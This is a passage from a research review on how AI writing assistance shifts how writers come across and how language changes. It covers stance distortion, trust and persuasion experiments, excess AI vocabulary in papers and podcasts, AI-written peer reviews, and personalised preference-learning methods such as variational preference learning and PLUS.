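This changed which output the writer saw, not the assistants themselves. It used the same kind of reward model that developers use in RLHF, but trained to predict readers' impressions instead of raters' preferences.

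### Why writers liked the faithful version less

Writers preferred the ordinary AI paragraph to their own in 58.9% of cases, but preferred the reranked one in only 48.8%. Reranking had also reduced gains that they welcomed, by 27.3% for apparent confidence, 26.9% for clarity and 16.7% for apparent knowledge.

These losses occur because readers' impressions of a writer are correlated. Across all the paragraphs, writers who seemed more extreme also seemed more confident (a correlation of 0.60), clearer (0.52) and more knowledgeable (0.28). A sentence like "The government must act now" makes its author seem both confident and extreme, so a system that selects the candidate that sounds least extreme will tend to select one that sounds less confident too. In general, the more strongly an impression was correlated with extremity, the more reranking reduced the distortion in it (a correlation of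 0.72).

If raters judged as these writers did, the drop in preference would affect training. Ignoring ties, the odds that writers preferred the AI version to their own paragraph were about 1.43 for the ordinary version and 0.95 for the reranked one. With the writer's paragraph as the common comparison, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the ordinary version a reward advantage of about 0.41, almost the same as in the earlier example where raters chose polished phrasing 60% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, tuning would multiply the odds of the ordinary version over the more faithful, reranked one by almost 60. A preference for confident, clear prose would be enough to cause this, even if no rater liked extreme opinions.

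Röttger and colleagues expect developers to have little incentive to train more faithful assistants unless someone resolves this trade-off between quality and keeping the writer's stance. Their study shows the trade-off for only one method, so it doesn't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable. Part of the loss in quality may come from verbalized sampling, the method's first step, which can lower quality. The reranked paragraphs were produced this way, while the ordinary ones came from a plain request. Including paragraphs chosen at random from the same ten candidates would have separated the effect of the sampling from the effect of keeping the writer's stance.

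Ten candidates may also be too few to include a paragraph that is both moderate and clear, although a careful human editor could write one. The readers rated clarity as well as stance, so researchers could train another reward model on the clarity ratings and choose the clearest candidate among those that stay close to the target. If writers still disliked the result, that would be much better evidence that they want the distortion itself.

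### Trust and persuasion

The last two studies tested whether the changed impressions affect what readers do. Both used pairs of paragraphs from the main study, each with a writer's own paragraph and a version that a model had written from bullet points. The researchers left out pairs in which the writer preferred her own version. For each remaining pair, they averaged the size of the differences between the two paragraphs over the 20 attributes rated from 0 to 100. They kept the 200 pairs with the largest average differences and the 200 with the smallest.

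To measure trust, the researchers had 802 readers play an economic game. In each of four rounds, a reader saw a paragraph, received 20p and decided how much of it to give the paragraph's author. The reader believed that the author would get three times the gift and could send some of it back. In fact, the researchers paid every reader 1.5 times whatever they had given, so someone who gave away all 20p ended with 30p.

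To measure persuasion, the researchers asked 7,996 readers for their opinion on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it, and calculated how far each reader had moved towards the paragraph's position. Every reader also saw an irrelevant text, for example about coral reefs or lighthouses, to show how much opinions shift when people just answer the same questions twice.

Readers gave more money to AI-assisted writers, and AI-assisted paragraphs moved their opinions further. Both advantages appeared mainly in the high-distortion pairs.

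The study supports a causal claim about the effect of reading one version instead of the other, because the researchers randomly assigned paragraphs to readers and each pair had the same writer, proposition and reasons. The evidence that distortion caused the extra trust and persuasion is weaker, because the researchers sorted pairs by how distorted they turned out to be rather than randomly assigning them to high or low distortion.

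Pairs can differ greatly because the model did something unusual or because the person wrote a hurried, vague paragraph that left much room for improvement. The high-distortion group probably contains many weak originals, and readers may have trusted the AI versions more only because the originals were bad. The measure of distortion also includes clarity, informativeness and relevance, where AI had some of its largest effects, so a pair could count as highly distorted mainly because the AI version was much better written.

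Röttger and colleagues have the material for a cleaner test. In the third study, each writer's bullet points were randomly assigned to become either an ordinary paragraph or a reranked one, and the reranked paragraphs distorted the writer's stance less. New readers could play the trust game with both kinds. This test would still not separate the effect of stance on trust from the effect of clarity, but the difference in trust could no longer depend on which writers had produced weak originals.

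In the trust game, the researchers told readers that another participant had written each paragraph. Readers who know about the AI may react differently. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found in an experiment with 261 people that readers trusted authors less and thought them less competent and likeable after learning that AI had helped. A job applicant may therefore benefit from AI assistance only while the employer assumes she wrote the letter herself. As more people use these tools, employers may discount good writing from everyone, including applicants who had no help.

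### More extreme or more neutral?

Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made writers seem more extreme, while Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy users wrote more neutral essays. The experiments differ in almost every way that could affect the result.

| | Essays on money and happiness | Political paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer an open question | Argue for a stated view |
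| What the model received | Whatever the user typed in a chat | A rating, bullet points or a full paragraph |
| Models | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3, ChatGPT-4o |
| Who judged the stance | GPT-4o, as for, against or neutral | Human readers, from 0 to 100 |
| Compared with | Other people writing alone | The same writer's own paragraph |

Both results could be true of the same set of texts. If some writers abandoned their position and the rest argued theirs more forcefully, there would be more neutral texts, and the average extremity could also rise. Three categories can't show that an essay in favour has become more strongly in favour.

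The evidence for greater extremity is better, because it comes from human readers and compares each writer with herself. But it is mostly about people who told the model which side they were on. Someone who asks a chatbot whether money brings happiness hasn't told it to take a side, and "it depends" is a sensible answer.

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found the same contrast between tasks. Models gave more polarised responses to requests for writing assistance than to requests for information or for the model's own view. The paper attributes this mostly to compliance, since users who ask for help with an argument usually say which side to argue.

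But compliance doesn't explain why a model would overshoot. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stance Drift* with nine models and 112 debate topics. They told a model to write an argument about a proposition from one of five stances, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". The same model then read the argument in a new session and judged which stance it expressed. When GPT-5.4 had argued from "Agree strongly", it identified that stance 99.6% of the time. The figure was 70.3% for "Neutral", but only 14.7% for "Agree" and 13.6% for "Disagree".

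Across the nine models, the most common failures were moderate stances becoming strong, neutral ones becoming opinionated, and stances switching sides. In one of the paper's examples, the original stance was that people should stop using AI, and GPT-5.4 sometimes reversed it.

The best remedy was to have GPT-5.4 check its work with more reasoning, which raised the share of stances preserved from 59.3% to 77.5%. Moderate stances still became strong ones about 30% of the time, a rate calculated from the published figures.

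Some of this may come from the reading model, which could rate any one-sided argument as strong agreement. A small comparison with human readers, on a single proposition, suggested that both the writing and the model's reading of it contributed. The study also didn't include arguments written by people, who might sound just as extreme when they defend a moderate view in a few sentences. Röttger and colleagues made that comparison, and in their experiment the AI version seemed more extreme than the person's own.

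An assistant can also push everyone's writing towards the same side of an issue. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve social media posts or to draft them from an argument, while preserving the original voice and meaning. The texts covered 13 contested topics, and automatic classifiers scored how strongly each one supported or opposed its topic. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, moved the posts it improved towards support on every topic except atheism. Results for the other models were broadly similar.

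Such a tilt makes supporters sound more extreme and opponents sound milder. Average extremity might hardly change, so an experiment that measures only extremity could miss the tilt. Röttger and colleagues used equal numbers of propositions from the left and the right, which suits a general estimate but could hide opposite effects on different topics.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also worked out what a small tilt could do if people adjust their views to the opinions they see. In the simplest version of their model, an opinion $x$ between 0 and 1 appears to others as

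$$f(x)=mx+(1-m)\nu$$

where $\nu$ is the opinion towards which the assistant pulls and $m$ is the share of the original that survives. Everyone keeps some weight on their starting opinion and otherwise moves towards what their contacts appear to think.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, the assistant pulls towards 0.8 with $m=0.9$, and people give 20% of the weight to their starting opinion. One edit makes a person at 0.5 appear to be at 0.53. But her contacts respond to the edited opinion, and the assistant then edits their posts too. Opinions finally settle where

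$$x=0.2\times0.5+0.8\times(0.9x+0.1\times0.8)$$

which gives $x\approx0.586$. The eventual shift is almost three times as large as the first. These numbers are invented, and real people may not respond so predictably. In this model, though, a bias too small for any one writer to notice can still move a group.

### Whether human ratings are responsible

Röttger and colleagues think the distortions most likely arise because developers optimise models for outputs that human raters favour, and raters may like answers that seem well informed, confident or upbeat. They infer this in the paper's discussion, but none of the five studies tests it, because they all used finished assistants, without versions from before preference tuning to compare them with.

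The results make the explanation plausible. Writers preferred the distorted text, and their preference weakened when the researchers reduced the distortion. This shows an incentive that could affect training, but it doesn't show that training was affected, and supervised fine-tuning could have the same effect.

Tsirtsis and colleagues point to other possible causes. They suggest that models from different families share opinions and biases because their developers trained them on much of the same internet text. A model's instructions can also matter. When the researchers tested the "Explain this post" feature on the social network X, X's Grok model more often supplied context that agreed with posts opposing abortion than with posts supporting abortion rights. They traced this to one guideline that X gives the model, so the difference here didn't depend on new training.

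Researchers could use the main study's public data to compare a model's writing before and after preference tuning at fairly low cost. They could give the writers' bullet points to both versions of an open model such as Tülu 3, use a reward model trained on the readers' ratings to predict how extreme and confident each paragraph would seem, and have human readers check any difference.

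## AI-assisted language in peer review, research papers and speech

Most participants in the experiments described so far wrote for strangers and had little to lose if a model misrepresented them. Abdulhai and colleagues also studied reviewers for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. These researchers had reputations to protect, since senior members of the field can see who wrote each review. ICLR forbids reviewers to generate reviews with AI, but the commercial AI-text detector Pangram classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews as AI-generated.

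### Human and AI reviews of the same papers

Abdulhai and colleagues compared 18,000 reviews of about 9,000 papers. In their method section, they say each paper had one review that Pangram classified as entirely human and one that it classified as entirely AI-written. Without this pairing, AI reviews could seem more generous just because they covered better papers. In a chart caption, they instead say they selected the reviews because all were about language models. GPT-4o listed common strengths and weaknesses, such as novelty, and marked which ones each review mentioned.

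Human reviewers were 32% more likely than AI reviewers to praise a paper's clarity or comment on the relevance of the research, and 58% more likely to criticise its clarity. AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work) and 84% more likely to comment on scalability (whether a method would work on larger problems). These percentages are relative, so they can make small gaps sound large. About 17% of human reviews praised clarity, compared with 12% or 13% of AI reviews, because the chart's caption and the text give different percentages.

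According to the paper's abstract, AI reviews gave scores a full point higher on average than human reviews. The results section gives averages of 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human ones, a difference of 0.3 points, which is about 7% and not the 10% reported there. The 0.3-point difference is more credible because the paper reports the averages behind it.

AI use may not have caused even that difference. Reviewers chose whether to use AI, and someone short of time or expertise might be more likely both to use it and to give a lenient score. Pairing the reviews by paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. A reviewer could also decide on a score and have the model write only the justification.

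The comparison also depends on Pangram's classifications. The company produced both the 21% estimate and the technical report that Abdulhai and colleagues cite for the detector's low rate of false positives. Anand and colleagues' experiment suggests that Pangram recognises chatbot prose, but it doesn't show how often the detector wrongly flags human reviews. If it flagged 1% of them, roughly 600 of the 15,750 flagged reviews, or about 4%, would be human, and random mistakes at that rate would hardly affect the results.

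Systematic mistakes would be worse. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) note in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* that trained detectors can mistake unconventional varieties of English for AI text. If Pangram is more likely to flag reviews with stock phrases about reproducibility and scalability, the way it sorted the reviews would explain some of the difference in criteria. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the detector could make errors and introduce correlations.

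Labeling with GPT-4o could also introduce bias, because a review with a heading called "Reproducibility" is easier to label than one with a complaint about missing code, even if both make the same point.

### Counting excess words in biomedical abstracts

We can estimate how much AI writing a body of text contains without classifying any single document. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues adapted a method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic. They calculated the share of abstracts that contained each word in each year, using 15.1 million PubMed abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. They then predicted each word's share in 2024 by extending its trend from 2021 to 2022, leaving out 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected it.

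"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted. For common words, the difference is more informative than the ratio. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted, which suggests that AI had processed at least 5.2% of all abstracts.

A list of words gives a better estimate. If $P_G$ is the observed share of abstracts with at least one word from a list $G$, and $Q_G$ is the predicted share, the excess is

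$$\Delta_G=P_G-Q_G$$

Each abstract counts only once, however many of the words it contains. Ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave an excess of 13.4%, and a separate list of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%. Kobak and colleagues therefore estimate that AI had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year. The study's 2024 preprint, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, used data only up to June of that year and estimated at least 10%.

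Ordinary changes in research topics don't explain the excess. During the pandemic, nearly all the words that spiked were about subject matter, such as "respiratory". In 2024, nearly all were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs. One abstract from 2023 begins "By meticulously delving into the intricate web connecting".

The method misses AI-processed abstracts that contain none of the listed words, so the true share could be much higher than 13.5%. But it also assumes that AI added all the extra words. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether some came from authors who have picked up the words and now use them unaided, though they expect that effect to be much smaller and slower. If they are wrong, the true share could be lower than 13.5%.

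The estimate was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia, and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Authors in the second group may use AI more, perhaps for help with English. Alternatively, native speakers may use it just as often but notice and delete the odd words.

### Forty-four years of papers from one conference

Kosch and colleagues looked for similar changes in the full text of all 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Papers for the 2024 conference were the first that could have involved ChatGPT, because authors submitted them in September 2023. The table compares the 2021–2023 conferences with the 2024–2026 conferences.

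| Measure | 2021–2023 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average word length, in letters | 5.36 | 5.63 |
| Reading ease (lower is harder) | 29.4 | 22.3 |
| Variety of vocabulary within a paper | 91.4 | 108.6 |
| Hedges per 10,000 words | 95.9 | 97.8 |
| Variation in sentence length | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The changes in the first three rows are larger than any earlier change between consecutive three-year periods at CHI. Hedging hardly changed, so these papers show no sign that AI is removing words like the student's "perhaps" on a large scale.

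Kosch and colleagues conclude that the conference's prose did not become homogenised, partly because its vocabulary became more varied. But they measured variety within each paper, which can increase even as papers become more similar to each other. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, autocomplete gave Indian writers a more varied vocabulary and also made their essays more like American ones.

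Their measure of shared phrasing is a better test. For each year, they repeatedly sampled 25 papers and calculated the share of distinct four-word phrases that appeared in at least two of them. This share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. The increase began before ChatGPT existed and disappeared in 2026, when AI use was probably most widespread, so AI is unlikely to be its main cause.

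This conflicts with the laboratory results less than it seems to. Padmakumar and He compared essays that answered the same question, while two papers at CHI may have almost nothing in common except their format. Authors also edit a paper over months, which gives them many chances to restore their own phrasing. And a count of four-word phrases would miss similar arguments made in different words.

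The increase in word length also seems to have started before chatbots were available. Kosch and colleagues estimate that it began at the 2021 or 2022 conference, and authors submitted papers for the 2021 conference in September 2020. Most of the increase came after chatbots were available, with average word length rising from 5.3 letters in 2020 to 5.4 in 2023 and 5.8 in 2026. The researchers describe AI as accelerating an older trend, which fits these figures. But the conference also abolished page limits in 2021 and grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, which brought in many new authors, and the researchers can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of AI.

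Individual words give clearer evidence of AI use, at least for a while. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. It rose almost as much in papers that never mention language models, so quotations from chatbots don't explain the spike. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 in 2022 to 0.83 in 2024 and reached 1.23 in 2026.

Kosch and colleagues suspect that "delve" declined because newer models stopped producing it, rather than because authors learned to delete it. They argue that if authors had been avoiding words known as signs of AI, more of those words would have declined. In either case, a word list from 2024 will miss a lot of AI writing from 2026, and a fall in the listed words doesn't mean that fewer people are using AI.

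### Words that people say aloud

A chatbot can put "delve" into a paper without the author adopting the word, but people in an unscripted conversation have to produce it themselves. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for ChatGPT's vocabulary in podcasts and have since extended their data to April 2026. They kept 824,634 episodes that had at least two speakers, several exchanges, and speech that a classifier judged from the audio to be spontaneous. To identify the words ChatGPT uses unusually often, they had OpenAI's models edit thousands of scientific abstracts and compared the vocabulary before and after.

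A rise in "delve" after November 2022 could be ordinary language change, so Yakura and colleagues used a technique called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT. For each word, they combined other words with similar trends into a weighted average that closely matched its use over the previous six years. They used only words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, and excluded close synonyms, since "explore" might fall because "delve" had replaced it. The estimated effect is the gap between the word's actual use and this average after ChatGPT's release.

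| Podcasts | "Delve", 13–18 months after release | "Delve", last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Mixed sample | +9% | −35% |

The 95% interval for the 44% rise runs from 22% to 63%. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 of the comparison words, none departed from its predicted path as sharply as "delve" did. Of ChatGPT's 36 most favoured words, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, and the increases were clear for 13 of them, including "boast" and "meticulous". The researchers also reran the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, and found no comparable effect.

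This is good evidence that something associated with ChatGPT's release changed how people talk on these podcasts, but weaker evidence that the speakers had absorbed the words. The classifier analyzed the middle of each episode, but a word counted if it appeared anywhere, including in any introduction or advert read from an AI-written script. Podcast hosts and guests are also an unusual group, and the much smaller rise in the mixed sample could be chance.

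In an experiment with 496 people, Yakura and colleagues tested whether people pick up a chatbot's word choices. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. When they later chose between the two words for a picture, 63% of their choices matched the chatbot's. Only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

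Random assignment shows that the chatbot caused the difference, but the delay was only a few minutes. Participants also had a practical reason to repeat a word that had just worked, because they were describing the pictures for a future player of the same game. Human conversation partners produce effects of a similar size. The experiment therefore shows that people pick up words from chatbots much as they do from each other, but it doesn't show that they keep using those words.

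Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), a separate group, found a similar but weaker effect in academic speech. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* compared more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences. Words typical of language models, such as "significant", became more frequent in both, though the researchers described the effect on speech as only beginning to emerge. Conference speakers often work from prepared text, so this only partly supports the podcast result.

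The later decline of "delve" in speech is harder to explain by changes in the models alone. If people had only stopped seeing the word in chatbots' answers, its use would probably have returned to the old level rather than fallen a third below it. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid words that listeners associate with AI. The size of the drop in the mixed sample is uncertain, with an interval from 7% to 57%, and the comparison words become a less reliable guide over time.

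### How changed language can return to the models

None of these studies can show which stage of training led chatbots to overuse certain words, because the writers and speakers studied encountered only finished models. The overuse can also change quickly from one model to the next. When Yakura and colleagues had models edit the abstracts of scientific preprints, GPT-3.5 Turbo multiplied the odds of "delve" appearing by about 380 and GPT-4o by about 40, while GPT-5 made the word slightly rarer than in the originals. OpenAI could have caused this decline with new ratings, new examples or a deliberate correction.

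Developers train base models on papers, web pages and other text, which now includes chatbot output and words that people may have learned from chatbots. Suppose chatbots wrote 10% of a new training set and used a certain word ten times as often as people do. The word's frequency in that data would be $0.9\times1+0.1\times10=1.9$ times the human rate. If tuning again made the word ten times as common, the next chatbot would use it 19 times as often as people originally did.

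Ratings could strengthen or stop this cycle. Zhang and colleagues' theory of typicality bias implies that raters who read chatbot prose every day may come to prefer it because it is familiar. But raters can also start to dislike a phrase once they recognise it as a sign of AI, as Juzek and Ward's participants may have done with "delve".

Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer serve as an independent source of variety for models trained increasingly on AI text. They illustrate this with a simulation in which one well-connected source spreads a word even to people who have no contact with that source. But they did not measure how much AI-influenced speech enters training data or how it affects the resulting models. Kobak and colleagues' estimate shows that AI has influenced a sizeable share of one likely source of training text, but it does not show whether that text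 has changed any model.

Researchers would find it difficult to separate this route from direct copying between models, but the effect on ratings should be easier to measure. They could show current raters pairs of answers that people judged in 2022 and see whether preferences have moved towards or away from the chatbots' style.

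## Systems that learn from the individual writer

If raters choose polished phrasing 60% of the time, they may all slightly prefer it, or most may strongly prefer it while the rest strongly prefer plain phrasing. For example, polish wins 60% of comparisons if five raters in eight choose the polished version nine times out of ten and the other three choose the plain version nine times out of ten. A single reward model learns the same preference in both cases. In the earlier example with $\beta=0.1$, the tuned model then writes plain prose about 4% of the time for everyone, including the three in eight who almost always prefer it.

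In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues used the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is. They showed that when context is hidden, standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count, which depends on how often an answer beats the others and not on how much the result matters to anyone. Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates both the average and the spread of each answer's reward. A developer can see from a wide spread that people disagree about polish, but an assistant can't use it to work out whether the current user wants polish.

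Choosing the style that wins the most comparisons can leave writers worse off on average. Suppose polished text is worth 1 unit more than plain text to 70% of writers, while plain text is worth 4 units more to the other 30%. If both groups choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, polished text wins 51.7% of the comparisons. A model that always writes polished text gives writers an average of 0.7 units, compared with 1.2 for a model that always writes plain text.

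In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Paul Gölz and colleagues (2025) define a training method's "distortion" as the best achievable average utility divided by the average the method delivers, which is about 1.7 in this example. The term refers to lost utility, not altered text. In the worst case, the ratio for RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with how decisively people choose, or have no upper limit, depending on which pairs of answers raters see. According to a 2026 reply, RLHF does much better if developers clip the rewards, which keeps them within fixed limits. Worst cases are also a poor guide to ordinary ones, and even a perfect ratio would only mean that users do well on average, so a minority could still get prose it dislikes.

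### Inferring a preference from a few choices

A developer can instead let the reward depend on the user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, do this by adding a hidden variable $z$ for the user's taste to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,z)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1,z)-r(x,y_2,z)\big)$$

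Nobody has to label $z$. A network called an encoder reads a few comparisons that the user has already made and produces a range of plausible values for $z$, which is just a list of numbers. The reward model draws a value from that range and uses it to score new answers. Training adjusts both networks together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid c)}\big[\log P(\text{the user's choices}\mid z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid c)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

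where $c$ is the set of earlier comparisons, $q$ is the encoder's range for this user, and $p$ is a default range that all users share. The first term favours values of $z$ that predict what the user chose. The second keeps the encoder near the default unless the comparisons justify moving away from it. The width of the range also shows how uncertain the system is about a user, which Poddar and colleagues use to learn preferences actively, by choosing what to ask.

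The method can fail without any obvious sign. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that when users have supplied few comparisons and the reward model is very flexible, it can learn to ignore $z$ and score text the same way for every user.

Even if a system infers a writer's preferences correctly, tuning still exaggerates them. Suppose a writer chooses plain phrasing 60% of the time and more polished phrasing the other 40%. If a developer tunes a model against her personal reward with $\beta=0.1$, the polished share of the model's output falls from 30% before tuning to about 0.7%. The output leans toward the style she prefers, but far more than her own choices do. To match her actual mix, the developer would need a weaker reward, a higher $\beta$ or a different training goal.

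*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment (2025)* argues that methods like this one wrongly assume people know what they prefer in an unfamiliar situation. It proposes a guided conversation in which a language model helps the user work out her values before turning them into a reward.

### Describing the user in words

A list of hidden numbers is no use to a writer who wants to know why her assistant keeps shortening her sentences. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, replace the numbers with a short written description. Their method, called PLUS, trains two models in turn:

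1. A summariser reads the user's past conversations and writes a description $z$ of her preferences.
2. A reward model reads the description and scores two answers, one that the user chose and one that she rejected.
3. The summariser earns a reward of $\log\sigma\big(r(y_w\mid z)-r(y_l\mid z)\big)$, which is higher when the description helped the reward model predict her choice.
4. The reward model then trains on the new descriptions, and the cycle repeats.

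If a description is so vague that the reward model gives the user's actual choice a probability of only 50%, the summariser's reward is $\ln 0.5$, or about −0.69. If the description raises that probability to 80%, the reward is $\ln 0.8$, or about −0.22. In a test with users who preferred reading about either cats or dogs, an untrained summariser wrote that one user "prefers short, factual information", which was irrelevant. The trained summariser wrote that the user was interested in cat behaviour and wanted to exclude dogs.

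Nam and colleagues compared PLUS with other reward models of the same small size. The table shows how often each one predicted the user's choice.

| Reward model | Cats or dogs | Birds or rabbits, after training on cats and dogs | Helpfulness or honesty | Mixtures of four qualities | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everybody | 44.2% | 49.5% | 58.1% | 53.5% | 59.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 100% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 54.2% | 60.4% |
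| Past choices pasted into the prompt | 100% | 72.5% | 59.6% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| PLUS | 99.8% | 93.7% | 69.4% | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Given the user's true preference | 100% | 100% | 69.1% | 70.6% | – |

Variational preference learning succeeded on the test with cats and dogs, but it did little better than a single reward model on the harder tests and no better than chance with new animals. PLUS seems to have learned to find a preference in someone's history instead of memorising the preferences in its training data. Training the reward model together with the model that writes the descriptions also mattered. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for a larger reward model, accuracy on helpfulness or honesty was only 59.3%.

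The first four columns show results for artificial users, each with a preference the researchers assigned. The last column uses PRISM, a collection of conversations between about 1,500 people in 75 countries and some 20 language models. Nam and colleagues trained on data from 1,000 of these people and tested whether a user's earlier conversations could predict their choices in a new one. PLUS beat the single reward model by only 3.1 percentage points, and all the personalised methods did poorly on people who were not in the training data. Real tastes are harder to infer than an assigned preference for cats, and six conversations on unrelated subjects may not contain enough evidence.

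When GPT-4o had PLUS's description of the user, its answers beat its ordinary ones 72% of the time. A reward model, rather than the users, judged the answers using preferences that people had stated in a survey, so the result shows that the answers fit a model of what people said they like. The 308 users in that test were new to the system, so it is odd that the descriptions helped so much when the reward models predicted new users' real choices so badly.

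Nam and colleagues suggest that users could read and correct the system's description of them, but did not test this. A writer could delete "prefers a formal tone" if the system had inferred it from a week of job applications. The description would also be a record of her views and habits, so the developer would have to protect it. Yanming Wan and Natasha Jaques worked on both of these methods and on the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, who attribute some of the changes they found in people's writing to the lack of such methods.

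### Learning from edits

People who use a language model to write an email rarely compare two drafts, but they do correct the one they get. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao et al., 2024) proposes a framework for learning from those corrections, called PRELUDE, and a method called CIPHER. When a user asks for a new text, CIPHER finds the most similar past requests and adds the preferences it inferred from them to the prompt. If the user then edits the draft substantially, a language model compares the two versions and describes what the user seems to prefer. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps its existing description. CIPHER doesn't change the language model's weights, so it also works with commercial models.

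*PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that offers one-click revisions based on a user's earlier edits to emails. In the interviews behind it, one participant said that chatbots always opened with "I hope this message finds you well" and that they always replaced it with a personal greeting, but no program saved this preference. Another participant consistently cut long explanations.

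Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 playing a user who had a written preference and edited any draft that violated it. They scored the method by how little editing its drafts needed. PROSE, a 2025 successor by Stéphane Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, refines the preferences it infers and checks them against several writing samples. Simulated users make such methods easy to compare, but they correct every violation. In Röttger and colleagues' study, real writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, even though the paragraphs changed how readers saw the writers. A system that treats an unedited draft as correct would have taken the other 77% as evidence that its drafts needed no changes.

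### Trials with real writers

Three studies gave people personalised tools. In their main reported results, none compared the assisted text with what the writer meant or would have written alone.

*It was 80% me, 20% AI* (Hwang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 19 professional writers each wrote one short passage with a version of GPT-4 that had samples of their work, and another with an ordinary version. They used the two versions in random order and learned the difference only afterwards. The writers liked the personalised tool, but many of their concerns about authenticity were about the experience of making the work rather than whether the words sounded right. They wanted personalisation to help them develop as writers and to support stages of writing other than producing text.

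Thirty keen readers couldn't tell the AI-assisted passages, personalised or not, from passages the writers wrote alone. This is weak evidence that the tool preserved anyone's voice, because a reader who doesn't know an author's work can't tell whether a passage sounds like that author. A test with 30 readers could also fail to detect a modest ability to spot the difference.

PersonaMail instead asks the user about the situation before writing, including factors such as her relationship with the recipient. She can then revise the opening, the purpose or the justification separately. In the interviews, one person had wanted to express frustration, sadness and apology in different parts of the same message, which a single tone setting can't do. Sixteen people compared the system with a standard chatbot. They rated the quality of its drafts 5.81 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.31 for the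 chatbot's, and finished later tasks 42% faster when they reused saved strategies. These results measure liking and speed. The test also compared a whole new interface with a chat window, so learning from the user may account for only part of the gain.

In the largest of the three, *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email alone, a proposal with suggestions from an AI model, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", the same kind of tool presented as a writing coach. Suggestions were at most one sentence long and appeared only on request. For half the participants, the tool had a short sample of their earlier writing to imitate.

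People felt less ownership of the texts they wrote with AI, by 1.0 point for the proposal and 0.85 for the cover letter on a seven-point scale. Every participant did a given task under the same condition, so part of this drop could come from the difference between an email and a cover letter. Task differences don't explain the effect of personalisation. Participants whose suggestions imitated their own style felt 0.43 points more ownership than the others, a little under half of the others' drop, and took about five percentage points more of their text from the model.

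People therefore felt more ownership of the text when they had written a smaller share of it. That may be fine if the suggestions said what the writer would have said. But a writer may also find it easier to accept a claim she doesn't quite believe when the sentence sounds like her. The study's main outcomes were ownership, workload and quality, which can't distinguish between these two cases. The gain in ownership also may not hold elsewhere, since Hwang and colleagues cite earlier research in which personalised tools added little to it.

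Röttger and colleagues' design could test faithfulness if the researchers randomly assigned each writer an ordinary assistant or a personalised one.

### When personalised assistants keep writing varied

Even if personalisation worked for each writer, whether it also kept a whole population's writing varied would depend on what the assistants learn from, according to a mathematical model in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026). The model represents a writer's style as a set of frequencies, such as how often she uses a contraction when she could. Each writer has a preferred style, and over time she settles at a compromise between that style and her assistant's. The number $\lambda$ is the weight she gives to the assistant's style.

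With one shared assistant, the difference between any two writers shrinks to $1-\lambda$ times the difference between their preferred styles. Retraining the assistant on everyone's writing changes where people end up, but leaves the differences between them the same size. With personalised assistants, the remaining share is

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\rho\lambda}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of an assistant's feedback that comes from its own user instead of the whole population.

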